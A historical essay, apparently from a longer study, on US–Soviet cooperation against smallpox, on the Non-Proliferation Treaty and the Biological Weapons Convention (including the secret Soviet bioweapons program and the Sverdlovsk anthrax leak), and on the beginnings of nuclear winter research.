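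For the next six years the smallpox program did little. Henderson later put its budget at $100,000 to $200,000 a year. One doctor and a secretary ran it from Geneva, where the malaria division had twenty-eight professionals. Soviet delegates complained at one assembly after another. In 1965 one of them, M. A. Akhmeteli, said that malaria eradication seemed to be the WHO's "favourite daughter" and smallpox eradication a foster child.

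Rivalry explains only part of this neglect. In 1953, while the Soviet Union was absent, the WHO's first director-general proposed a smallpox campaign, but delegates from the United States, Britain, India and six other countries objected that the problem was regional or too little understood. His successor, Marcolino Candau, had worked in Brazil and did not believe that vaccinators could reach enough people in the Amazon. He was also reluctant to risk the WHO's reputation on a second eradication campaign while the one against malaria was faltering.

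American resistance was weakening before the White House took an interest. In 1963 an American delegate suggested paying for smallpox eradication out of the WHO's regular budget. A year later the American and Soviet delegations joined four others in sponsoring a resolution calling for a definite plan.

### Johnson's pledge and a narrow vote

By the early 1960s mosquitoes were becoming resistant to DDT, the insecticide on which the malaria campaign depended, and many American epidemiologists had come to think smallpox was a better target. In 1965 officials in the US health agencies saw a chance to win White House support for a smallpox campaign. The United Nations had declared an International Cooperation Year, and the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation in poorer countries. On May 18 President Lyndon Johnson announced that the United States was ready to work with others to make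 smallpox "a thing of the past by 1975".

He did not say how much the United States would spend. In November the White House announced a program against smallpox and measles for eighteen countries in western and central Africa. The program had grown out of a 1961 trial of an American measles vaccine in Upper Volta, now Burkina Faso.

In May 1966 Candau asked the assembly for a special smallpox budget of $2.4 million for the following year. Neither superpower wanted to pay that much through the WHO. The Soviet delegation supported a French proposal for about $1 million, and the Americans proposed $1.4 million. After both proposals failed, the assembly approved the full sum by 60 votes to 26, two more than the required two-thirds majority. It passed largely thanks to developing countries.

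The Science History Institute reports that the State Department told its delegates to support a budget for smallpox without openly supporting eradication, because it did not want to appear to be cooperating with Moscow. This would have been an odd instruction a year after Johnson publicly endorsed eradication. Washington, like Moscow, was generally reluctant to expand United Nations budgets, and that can explain the American vote just as well.

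The intensified campaign began in January 1967, when smallpox was killing about two million people a year. Henderson ran it on loan from the Communicable Disease Center (CDC) in Atlanta. Earlier plans had relied on vaccinating nearly everyone. His teams also searched for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around them, which proved more important than mass vaccination. From 1968 they used a two-pronged needle that cost half a cent and let the same amount of vaccine protect about four times as many people.

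Western and central Africa recorded their last cases in 1970, Brazil in 1971 and Asia in 1975. War in the Horn of Africa delayed eradication because refugees carried the virus from Ethiopia to Somalia. After the last outbreak, international commissions spent two years looking for hidden cases. They certified eradication in December 1979, and the World Health Assembly endorsed their finding in May 1980.

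### Who supplied the money, vaccine and staff

| Contributor | Cash and goods, including vaccine, 1967–1979 | Vaccine and staff |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $25.0 million | About 190 million doses; more than 100 technical staff |
| Soviet Union | $8.8 million | About 1.7 billion doses from 1958 on; epidemiologists and laboratory specialists |
| Sweden | $15.7 million | Mostly cash, for India and Bangladesh |
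| Netherlands | $2.8 million | Vaccine testing at Bilthoven |
| Canada | $2.5 million | Advice to vaccine laboratories in the Americas |
| Other governments, charities and UN bodies | $12.2 million | Smaller gifts of vaccine, and staff on loan |
| WHO regular budget | $33.6 million | 50 smallpox staff in 1967, later more than 100 |

*The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, another chapter of the official history, puts international spending at $98 million, with about a third from the WHO's regular budget and the rest from donations. CSIS gives a total of $64 million, which matches the donations alone. It also credits the United States with $32 million, which may include aid from before 1967 or some of America's dues to the WHO. In 1967 the United States paid nearly a third of the WHO's regular budget and the Soviet Union about a seventh. At those rates, dues would add roughly $11 million to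 the American contribution and $5 million to the Soviet one.

The vaccine figures differ for a similar reason. CSIS credits the Soviet Union with 1.4 billion doses, counting only those sent directly to other countries. Manela adds nearly 300 million sent through the WHO. Manela's total for the campaign, roughly two billion doses, covers only donations. By 1971 the countries and regions where smallpox was endemic were also making about 250 million doses a year.

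The money column understates the Soviet contribution. Donors set their own values on the vaccine they gave, usually $10 to $16 per thousand doses, but making a thousand doses cost an industrialized country $30 to $40. At that cost, the 1.7 billion Soviet doses would be worth $51 million to $68 million, at least twice the American contribution in the table. The comparison is rough, because the Soviet doses span two decades and may have been cheaper to make.

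CSIS counts participants from 73 countries, but most of the campaign's more than 150,000 field workers served in their own countries. According to *Lessons and Benefits*, the official history's closing chapter, many thousands of local health workers learned to vaccinate and trace disease by working on the campaign.

### Henderson and the Soviets

Soviet officials thought a Soviet should run the campaign because their country had proposed it, and they protested when Henderson got the job. In May 1967 Henderson nervously approached Dmitry Venediktov, the head of the Soviet delegation, to ask for continued donations of vaccine. As Henderson later told it, Venediktov said that the Soviets had checked him out, found him honest and a good scientist, and would support him fully. He added that once Soviet factories had an annual quota for the vaccine, they could be expected to fill it.

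Some of the Soviet vaccine did not work. Henderson could raise the problem without singling out Moscow because of a rule the WHO had adopted in 1958, when it accepted the first Soviet gift. The rule required the WHO to ensure that donated vaccine was of acceptable quality. From 1967 Henderson's staff applied it to all vaccine in WHO-supported programs, including doses the Soviet Union gave directly to other countries.

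Henderson visited Moscow that July and worked with Venediktov and others on quality controls. He also kept the matter private, writing in a confidential memorandum of October 1968 that problems with the Soviets should be "resolved quietly and effectively" and should "not be openly discussed".

The CDC's laboratory in Atlanta and the Research Institute for Viral Preparations in Moscow shared the advanced analysis of field samples. Experts from the United States, the Soviet Union, Canada, Britain and the Netherlands wrote a common manual for making and testing vaccine. Before each assembly, Henderson briefed the American and Soviet delegations, and he relied on both to keep smallpox on the agenda. He also got American and Soviet diplomats to press health officials who were slow to cooperate.

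Henderson remembered only one real failure of cooperation. Late in the campaign, the staff had adopted as a motto the phrase "final inch", from a novel by the Soviet dissident Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn. Ivan Ladnyi, the Soviet co-author of the final report, insisted on leaving the motto out of it. Manela thinks Henderson probably exaggerated the harmony, and finds from the archives that the relationship was "more fraught and fragile".

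The WHO made it easier for the two governments to work together because neither had to join the other's program. They could also give the WHO the credit, which Manela thinks neither would have conceded to the other. But in July 1966 senior WHO officials cut the headquarters budget for smallpox so deeply that Henderson offered to withdraw before he had started. They restored the money, but some regional offices remained skeptical.

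Henderson and Venediktov also benefited because the White House and the Kremlin took little sustained interest in the campaign after approving it. Manela observes that smallpox vaccine was hard to use as leverage over poor countries, unlike food aid, which Johnson had tried to use that way in India. The result was a kind of compartmentalization, though neither government seems to have adopted it deliberately.

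### Cooperation abroad, anti-communism at home

American officials gave different audiences different reasons for fighting disease. When he announced plans for International Cooperation Year, Johnson spoke of a struggle "not of man against man, but of man against nature". But an administration official defending health aid to an American audience set aside "all soft-spoken questions of humanity and brotherhood" and appealed to self-interest, saying "The best breeding place for Communism is disease and poverty." Manela found the undated text in the files of one of Johnson's aides. It concerns health aid in general, so it is better evidence of how officials promoted such programs than of why Johnson chose smallpox.

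Manela writes that, for hard-line anti-communists, the Soviet Union would be helping to bring about its own defeat. The humanity and national-security framings had supported opposite policies on the atomic bomb in 1946, but both supported sending smallpox vaccine to Africa. Neither government needed to believe that smallpox threatened human survival in order to cooperate. Zhdanov had argued for eradication on grounds of cost, and Henderson and Venediktov treated the campaign as technical work, much as critics of securitization recommend for other common dangers.

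Until the mid-1960s, competition for prestige encouraged each government to promote its own campaign and neglect the other's. When malaria eradication began to fail, the United States needed a new success, and smallpox eradication, a Soviet idea, was the most promising option. The two governments could then compete within the same program. Soviet officials could take pride in having proposed it and supplied the vaccine, while Americans could point to their funding and to Henderson, who always credited the Soviet Union with starting the program.

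Prestige is a relative gain, since a government wants to look better than its rival. In this case each side tried to get ahead by giving more, and a Soviet gift of vaccine to India did not reduce the value of an American program in Nigeria. Manela calls it a paradox that Cold War competition for influence in poor countries helped produce such successful collaboration.

### Détente and the timing of the campaign

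CSIS describes smallpox eradication as a practical application of détente, but it also uses the word for Khrushchev's policies of the 1950s. Nearly eight of the intensified campaign's eleven years came after the US–Soviet détente began in late 1969, so the popular view that the two countries cooperated on it at the height of the Cold War is mostly wrong.

But the two governments had committed themselves earlier. Johnson made his pledge in 1965, as the United States was escalating the war in Vietnam, and Venediktov promised his support in 1967. About half of the campaign's bilateral aid, which was nearly all American or Soviet, came in its first three years. This aid then fell from $4.3 million in 1969 to $1.0 million in 1973, because western and central Africa no longer needed it and India was making more of its own vaccine. Sweden was the largest donor when the campaign needed much more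 money in Asia in the mid-1970s.

In August 1968 Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia. Two months later, Henderson described relations with the Soviets as "most satisfactory" in his memorandum about keeping problems quiet. He addressed it to Karel Raška, the Czechoslovak head of the WHO's communicable disease division.

The campaign therefore did not need détente to start or to continue. It may have needed the absence of acute crisis, since no direct confrontation like those over Berlin and Cuba occurred from 1965 to 1968. The campaign also ended before the worst years of the early 1980s. Soviet troops had been in Afghanistan for five months when the assembly declared the world free of smallpox, but both governments' work on eradication was already finished.

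The delay before 1965 probably caused many deaths, but rivalry can't be blamed for all of the two million deaths a year. A campaign in 1959 would have lacked the new needle and Henderson's method of searching for outbreaks, so it might have taken longer. Many countries also made progress without much outside help. China, which was not in the WHO, ended smallpox on its own in about 1961, and by 1967 the number of countries and territories where the disease was endemic had fallen to 31.

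### Why smallpox was easy to share

Smallpox had no animal hosts, and a single vaccination protected people for years. Its rash was so distinctive that health workers could recognize the disease without a laboratory. Progress was also easy to see, because from 1967 the staff measured it by counting reported cases and the countries where the disease was still endemic.

The smallpox vaccine was useless as a weapon, and making it together gave away few secrets, but officials sometimes worried about such exchanges. In 1956 the Defense Department warned that the Soviets might turn the American scientist Albert Sabin's polio virus samples into weapons. The State Department let Sabin send them anyway, and by the end of 1959 Soviet doctors had given the resulting vaccine to more than 15 million people. The Russian scientist Lev Sandakhchiev recalls similar suspicions during the smallpox campaign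 in *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks*, and the Soviet Union was in fact secretly developing smallpox as a weapon.

Both superpowers also stood to save money. American officials estimated in the mid-1960s that routine smallpox vaccination cost their country $20 million a year, and later studies put the figure at almost $150 million. Even by the lower estimate, the United States would save more in two years than it spent on the whole campaign. Neither side had reason to fear the other's gain, because fewer cases in Soviet Central Asia did not make the United States less secure.

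Neither superpower had to do much else for the campaign. Both had already ended smallpox at home, so they did not have to accept foreign inspectors or stop anything they wanted to do. People in poorer countries faced harder demands. Their governments had voted for the campaign, and most people accepted vaccination, but eradication required vaccinating even those who refused. One American doctor recalled leading a team that broke into a tribal leader's house in Bihar, India, in the middle of the night. The man believed he had a religious duty to resist, and the team vaccinated him after a violent struggle.

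## Two weapons treaties compared: nuclear proliferation and biological weapons

In the decade after the test ban, the United States and the Soviet Union drafted two treaties against weapons that could kill millions of people. They negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to keep more countries from getting nuclear weapons, while American forces fought in Vietnam against an army that Moscow supplied. They signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, six weeks before Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty at their summit. Both superpowers kept their central promise under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the Soviet Union was already enlarging a secret biological weapons program when it signed the convention. That is surprising if rivals need good relations to cooperate, because relations were better when they agreed to the biological treaty.

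### The compromise over West Germany

In 1964 the main obstacle to a non-proliferation treaty was still the Multilateral Force, an American plan for a NATO fleet of ships with nuclear missiles and crews from several allied countries. American officials hoped that a share in the fleet would keep West Germany from wanting a bomb of its own. Soviet leaders, whose country had lost more than twenty million people in the war with Germany, thought the fleet would bring a German bomb closer.

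When Johnson became president, his highest ambition in foreign policy was to reduce the risk of nuclear war, according to McDonnell, and he wanted a treaty against proliferation. China's first nuclear test made a treaty more urgent. In January 1965 a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense, advised Johnson to put the treaty ahead of the proposed NATO nuclear fleet, but he was reluctant to disappoint the West Germans. The American draft treaty of August 1965 left room for a shared NATO force, but the Soviet draft a month later ruled one out, along with much of what NATO was already doing.

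By the end of 1966 Gromyko and Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, had found wording that both governments could accept. Countries with nuclear weapons would promise not to transfer the weapons, or control over them, to anyone. This ruled out a jointly owned fleet. But the text did not mention the American bombs already in West Germany, which American troops guarded and West German pilots trained to drop. American officials held that these bombs would change hands only once a war had begun, when the treaty would no longer apply. They told Moscow this, and Moscow did not contest it. McDonnell calls this often overlooked deal critical because it kept things in Europe as they were and denied West Germany an independent nuclear force.

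Relations were poor throughout these talks. In February 1965 American aircraft bombed North Vietnam while Kosygin was visiting Hanoi, and that summer Soviet crews began firing missiles at American planes. Neither government made the treaty depend on the war. But they were not in an acute crisis, since nobody expected Vietnam to lead to direct war between the superpowers. Each side also gave up fairly little in the compromise. Most NATO governments other than West Germany's were lukewarm about the fleet, and Moscow had no means of removing the American bombs it agreed to ignore.

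### An interest in everyone else's restraint

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China, which had all tested one before 1967. Every other member promises not to acquire them and to let International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors check that it is not diverting material from its civilian nuclear plants for weapons. In return, the five nuclear-armed members promise to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline.

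The superpowers had strong reasons to want this arrangement. In March 1963 Kennedy warned that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Each new arsenal would add ways for a nuclear war to start, and an ally with its own bomb could ignore a superpower's advice or drag that superpower into a war. Moscow worried most about West Germany, and both governments had worried about China since at least 1963. Keeping the bomb from West Germany made the Soviet Union safer without making the United States less safe, so the relative-gains problem that had helped ruin the Baruch Plan hardly arose.

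*The Shortcomings of Indeterminacy in Arms Control Regimes* (2007), a legal study of the biological weapons treaty, argues that governments negotiating disarmament may care less about limiting the competition between themselves than about gaining an advantage over third parties. This applies even better to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave both superpowers a legal basis for objecting to other countries' nuclear weapons without requiring them to dismantle any of their own.

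They also exempted themselves from inspection. The Soviet government had resisted inspectors on its own territory throughout the test ban talks, but it pressed for them in West Germany. As in Antarctica, it was willing to accept inspectors who would learn nothing about the Soviet Union. In December 1967 Johnson responded to complaints that the treaty was unequal by offering to open America's civilian nuclear plants to inspectors. Moscow made no similar offer until the 1980s.

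Many of the countries that the treaty was meant to restrain resented it. Its preamble refers to the devastation that nuclear war would bring "upon all mankind", but the governments best able to cause that devastation were asking all other countries to forgo nuclear weapons. India refused to sign a treaty that let China keep its bomb, and Franz Josef Strauss, the West German finance minister, compared it to the Treaty of Versailles. In June 1968 the General Assembly endorsed the text by 95 votes to 4, but 21 countries abstained.

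### The invasion of Czechoslovakia

The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 59 other countries signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on July 1, 1968. President Johnson announced the same day that Washington and Moscow would soon open talks on limiting strategic missiles. The White House planned to announce on August 21 that he would visit the Soviet Union, but on the evening of August 20 the Soviet ambassador told him that troops were entering Czechoslovakia. Johnson dropped the announcement, and the missile talks did not open until November 1969.

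The invasion delayed the Non-Proliferation Treaty for a shorter time. Senate leaders put off the vote, and Nixon, who was running for president, supported the delay. But in February 1969, with Soviet troops still in Czechoslovakia, Nixon asked the Senate to approve the treaty, and in March it voted 83 to 15 in favor. The United States and the Soviet Union ratified the treaty that November, and it took effect on March 5, 1970.

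West Germany caused some of the remaining delay. The State Department's *Note on Sources* mentions American, Soviet and West German negotiations over ratification. West Germany signed only in late November 1969, a month after Willy Brandt became chancellor. The treaty therefore took effect in the first months of détente, but the governments had settled its terms and the Senate had approved it before détente began.

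The superpowers continued to cooperate against proliferation after détente soured. In August 1977 Soviet officials told Washington that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. American satellites confirmed the site, and Western governments pressed South Africa to abandon it. In December 1982, when US–Soviet relations were close to their worst, officials from the two countries began consulting regularly on proliferation.

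Other countries did most of the damage to the treaty. Iraq joined and then ran a secret weapons program while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Even so, far fewer countries got the bomb than Kennedy had feared. The treaty was not the only reason, because some countries on lists of potential nuclear powers never wanted a bomb and others relied on American protection.

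### Nixon's renunciation

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons in war but not their production. In August 1968, the month of the invasion of Czechoslovakia, Britain proposed a treaty to ban the weapons themselves. Negotiators had always dealt with biological and chemical weapons together, and the Soviet Union opposed separating them.

The United States began to reconsider its own program the following spring. According to summaries in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for an immediate review, and Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, recommended a full study. On November 25, 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, whatever other countries did. In his statement, Nixon (1969) supported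 the aims of the British draft but said he would try to ensure it included "necessary safeguards".

Nixon told the public that biological weapons might cause global epidemics and that mankind already held too many of the seeds of its own destruction. In private, he reportedly gave his staff a simpler reason, saying "We'll never use the damn germs" and that the United States would answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. *The Shortcomings of Indeterminacy in Arms Control Regimes* reports that military officials expected biological weapons to be of little use in battle or as a deterrent. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised Kissinger, argued that America's main interest was to keep other countries from getting them. A country with thousands of nuclear warheads gained nothing from a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy. The humanity and national-security framings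 both supported giving up the weapons, as they had both supported sending smallpox vaccine to Africa.

Nixon's decision was also the kind of unilateral step that Osgood had recommended. The United States carried it out without waiting for Moscow, and the Soviet response seemed encouraging. In March 1971 Moscow accepted a separate treaty on biological weapons, and on December 16 the General Assembly approved the text by 110 votes to none.

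### A treaty without inspectors

American and Soviet negotiators wrote the final text together. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, from a research center at the University of Maryland, reports that they removed two important parts of the British draft, a ban on research and the provisions for on-site verification. Cross (2021) explains that American officials thought Moscow unlikely to accept any on-site verification. They had less reason to insist on it than in the test ban talks, since the United States was giving up its biological weapons anyway and lost nothing by accepting a Soviet promise that nobody could check.

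The convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and transfer of biological weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) notes that it was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, but that it has no formal verification and relies on each member's own laws and on exchanges of information. Zanders (2001), in *Challenges to Disarmament Regimes*, contrasts it with the later treaty on chemical weapons, which has an inspectorate. A government that suspects a violation of the biological weapons convention can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council. In 1972, a complaint about the Soviet Union would have gone to a body in which it had a veto.

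Inspectors would have had a hard job in any case. The convention allows work with dangerous microbes for peaceful and protective purposes, because nobody can make a vaccine without samples of the microbe that causes the disease. Malet (2010), in *Biological Weapons and Security Dilemmas*, argues that both superpowers exploited this exemption for defensive research. Inspectors at a microbiology institute would have had to judge what its director intended, which is harder than recognizing a missile base in Antarctica.

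The United States was slow to ratify. The State Department notes that the renunciation was supposed to prepare the way for Senate approval of the Geneva Protocol and the new convention, but the Senate ratified neither in Nixon's first term. President Gerald Ford ratified both, and the convention took effect in March 1975.

### The Soviet expansion

According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Central Committee of the Communist Party approved a massive expansion of the Soviet program at the end of 1971, around the time the General Assembly voted for the ban. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, an occasional paper from the National Defense University in Washington, dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971. In both accounts, the Soviet government made the decision before it signed the treaty.

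The paper reports that the Soviet program had stagnated by the late 1960s, so its expansion was not inevitable. Many senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made biological ones unnecessary, and the military command considered closing the program. Soviet biology was also weak because the state had suppressed genetics for decades in favor of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko's false theories.

Yuri Ovchinnikov and Yefim Smirnov did most to revive the Soviet biological weapons program. Ovchinnikov, a gifted chemist in his thirties who advised the Politburo, feared that Soviet biology would fall hopelessly behind the West's. He seems to have concluded that the leadership would pay for modern biology only if it promised weapons. "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support," he supposedly said, after complaining that nobody would give him money for medicine. Several scientists who had worked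 in the program said he had no personal interest in biological weapons and used them to gain money and influence. Smirnov, the general in charge of the existing program, wanted to save it from its critics in the Defense Ministry.

Much of this account is secondhand. The defector Vladimir Pasechnik described a memorandum in which Ovchinnikov urged the leadership to apply the new biology to weapons, but Pasechnik had only heard about it from friends. The Defense Ministry has never published its reasons for the program, which it kept more secret than nuclear weapons because the program would soon be illegal. The word "biological" did not come up in long interviews with former Soviet military planners in the early 1990s.

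Fear probably helped Ovchinnikov and Smirnov win. The General Staff believed that the United States was well ahead in strategic weapons. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in 1969, and Soviet officials had hinted at an attack on China's nuclear plants. Soviet military intelligence routinely exaggerated American capabilities, which helped the armed forces get money for their projects. In 1970 an American army journal ran an article speculating about future biological weapons. In Moscow such an article would have signaled official approval, and the paper suggests that Soviet officers may have read the American one the same way.

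Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons did not reassure Soviet officials. The United States destroyed its stocks in front of the American and foreign press. In August 1972 it let the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visit former weapons laboratories that it was converting to cancer research, but he complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told scientists in the secret Soviet laboratories that the Americans were still working on biological weapons. According to the paper, the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known this was false, but may not have told everyone who took part in the decision. Visits by invitation could not prove that the work had stopped, because Soviet officials could always suspect that it had moved to a university or a drug company.

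Détente may have given Brezhnev a reason to approve the program. He faced opposition at home to better relations with the United States, and is quoted as telling the Politburo in 1971 that communists had to "string along with the capitalists for a while" but would continue their military programs. The paper suggests that a large new weapons program could have shown the critics that he was not going soft. This is conjecture, and other evidence in the paper weakens it. Former officials recalled that Brezhnev disliked military questions and left them to the Defense Ministry, so he may simply have approved what the generals asked for.

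### Sverdlovsk and the admission of 1992

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and the wind carried it over part of the city and nearby villages. At least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The army closed the plant but moved its work elsewhere.

The American government raised the outbreak publicly in March 1980, three months after the invasion of Afghanistan. In 1981 it also accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins in Southeast Asia, on evidence that Meselson and others attributed to bee droppings. Meselson also at first found the Soviet account of Sverdlovsk plausible. Without inspectors, outsiders had no good way to tell a true accusation from a mistaken one, and because relations were so bad, many people suspected each superpower of inventing charges against the other.

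Pasechnik defected in 1989 and told the British how large the Soviet biological weapons program was. US–Soviet relations were better than at any time since 1945. President George H. W. Bush and the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, raised the matter with Gorbachev privately, partly to avoid damaging a leader with whom they were settling many other issues. Early in 1991 Moscow let British and American experts visit some of its laboratories, but Gorbachev did not end the program.

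Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had continued to develop biological weapons in violation of the convention. In April he ordered the work to stop, and in May he said that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Meselson took a team to Sverdlovsk that summer. Their mapping showed that most victims had been in a narrow band downwind of the plant on the day of the release. Russia agreed to allow foreign visits but never opened the Defense Ministry's laboratories. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* says it remains unknown whether, or when, the program definitively ended. The Russian government maintains that it has no such weapons and does no illegal work on them, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*.

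The Biological Weapons Convention still lacks inspectors. Its members began negotiating a system of declarations and visits in 1994, but the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that the visits could expose commercial and defense secrets and would still miss cheating. A month earlier, President George W. Bush had met Vladimir Putin for the first time and called him trustworthy, so hostility between the two governments can hardly explain the refusal.

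Almost every country has joined the Biological Weapons Convention. Kiribati became the 189th member in May 2025, according to *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025). But members still cannot settle accusations that one of them has violated it. In October 2022 Russia complained to the Security Council about US-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council voted against an investigation. *Diplomacy disrupted* places the complaint in a long history of Russian disinformation about biological weapons. The charge was baseless, but the Council could have blocked a well-founded complaint in the same way.

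### Was this one of Sears's successes?

The biological convention is one of three cases that Sears studied in depth, along with atomic energy in the 1940s and artificial intelligence. Belfield notes in *Nathan Sears* that Sears counted both the convention and nuclear proliferation as successes. *Against Aschenbrenner* (Deogin 2024), an essay that applies Sears's theory to AI, more cautiously calls these cases "(semi-)successful".

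The American side of the case fits the theory well. Scientists warned that biological weapons endangered everyone, few in the armed forces wanted to keep them, and the president appealed to human survival when he announced an extraordinary measure. In the convention, the members declare that they are acting "for the sake of all mankind".

The Soviet side is much harder to call a success. Sears's test is whether states did enough to reduce the danger, and the Soviet Union greatly increased it. Belfield cites a judgment that the Soviet program was the only one in history with a capacity close to that of nuclear weapons. Defenders of the classification can reply that the convention helped to make biological weapons illegitimate, that most members seem to have obeyed it, and that without it Yeltsin would have had less wrongdoing to admit. These are real benefits, but they do not show that the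 great powers agreed to treat biological weapons as a threat to humanity, because the Soviet Union, one of the two that wrote the treaty, did not treat them as one.

Sears's three variables explain the violation better than his classification does. Soviet generals thought the distribution of power was unfavorable and feared that a new technology would make it worse. The domestic groups with access to the leadership wanted the weapons. Brezhnev, as far as anyone can tell, was not worried about the danger to humanity. All three variables therefore favored the national-security framing in Moscow while Soviet diplomats were negotiating the ban. The theory is wrong about this case only if signing the treaty counts as proof of consensus.

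### Interest, inspection and the state of relations

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Relations during the main bargaining | Hostile over Vietnam, but without a direct crisis | Early détente |
| Relations at signature | A lull seven weeks before the invasion of Czechoslovakia | Détente near its strongest |
| What the superpowers gave up | The NATO fleet; Soviet objections to American bombs in West Germany | A whole category of weapon |
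| Inspection of the superpowers | None | None |
| What they did afterward | Neither gave nuclear weapons to another country | The United States destroyed its stocks; the Soviet Union expanded its program |

The superpowers agreed about nuclear proliferation without détente, but the Soviet Union broke its promise about biological weapons even when relations improved. Its biological weapons program grew during the détente of the 1970s, the confrontation of the early 1980s and the relaxation under Gorbachev. A defender of détente could point out that the generals made their decision in 1971 or earlier, out of distrust that had built up over decades. But better relations during most of the 1970s did not lead them to reverse it.

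Self-interest explains more. Neither superpower wanted to give nuclear weapons to a third country, so neither was much tempted to break the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union had the same obligations under the biological convention, the same relations with each other and the same freedom from inspection, yet only the Soviet Union built a huge offensive program. American officials had decided that biological weapons were useless to them, while Soviet officials came to believe that the weapons would be useful, or at least that someone else might have them first.

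Another comparison shows the importance of verification most clearly. In December 1987 Gorbachev and Reagan signed a treaty abolishing their intermediate-range missiles, with inspectors at bases and factories in both countries. By mid-1991 the two sides had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. During the same years, also under Gorbachev, Soviet laboratories continued to develop biological weapons in violation of a treaty that had no inspectors. Gorbachev may not have fully controlled those laboratories, and missiles are far easier to count than microbes. But relations were good in both cases, so they cannot explain why the Soviet Union kept one treaty and broke the other.

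The comparison between the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the biological convention is not entirely fair, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly restrained other countries, while the convention required the superpowers to give up weapons of their own. That is a harder promise to keep, whether or not relations are good. The convention also came just as genetic engineering was making biology look more important to militaries, while no comparable discovery gave the superpowers a reason to start supplying other countries with nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty therefore shows that rivals can cooperate against a common danger during a proxy war, provided that most of the restrictions fall on other countries.

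## Nuclear winter and the ozone layer, 1979–1987

In the autumn of 1983, with US–Soviet relations at their worst in twenty years, American and Soviet scientists announced together that a nuclear war might darken and freeze much of the planet. The two governments did not sign a new treaty limiting nuclear weapons until 1987. During this period, they were also negotiating with many other countries to protect the ozone layer. Those talks produced a convention in 1985 and binding cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals in 1987, though few politicians described ozone loss as a threat to human survival.

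### From Afghanistan to the war scare

On December 12, 1979, NATO decided to station 572 new American missiles in Western Europe to counter the Soviet SS-20, unless negotiations made them unnecessary. Two weeks later, Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. According to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), the Reagan administration took office in 1981 convinced that Moscow wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. The administration's own talk of fighting such a war frightened many Americans, and in June 1982 about a million people gathered in New York to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons.

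In March 1983 Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announced his missile defense program, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). On September 1 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Later that month a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. In November NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet air units went on alert. Historians still dispute how much Soviet leaders feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack.

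### Smoke, cold and a satellite link to Moscow

The atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out in 1982 that fires in a nuclear war would fill the air with dark smoke. Five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, were already studying the dust that nuclear explosions would raise. Their work grew out of research on Mars, where dust storms warm the upper air and cool the ground. They added smoke to their calculations and called the predicted cooling nuclear winter.

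Burning cities produce soot, which absorbs sunlight and heats the air around it. The warm air carries the soot above the clouds, where rain can't wash it out. The ground below gets dark, cold and dry, and harvests fail even in countries far from the war. In the group's main scenario, 10,400 weapons exploded with a total yield of 5,000 megatons, a fifth of it on cities and industry. The fires put 225 million tons of smoke into the air and cut sunlight in the northern midlatitudes by more than 95 percent for over a week. Land temperatures stayed below freezing for about three months.

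Scientists at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, had reached similar results in August 1983. They estimated that a nuclear war could cool the continents by as much as 30°C (National Security Archive, *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War*, 2024). Edward Teller, the laboratory's founder, wanted to refute the nuclear winter hypothesis but conceded that he could not rule it out.

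Sagan introduced nuclear winter to the public in the Sunday magazine *Parade* on October 30, 1983, just before a two-day conference in Washington. Reason's skeptical article *Nuclear Winter* (1985) pointed out that the organizers had hired a public relations agency months earlier. Time's *Two new portraits of doomsday add fuel to the arms debate* reported that about 600 people attended and that four Soviet scientists spoke by satellite from Moscow. One was Evgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. His colleagues Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov had run the first three-dimensional climate simulation of a nuclear war, which also produced a nuclear winter over land.

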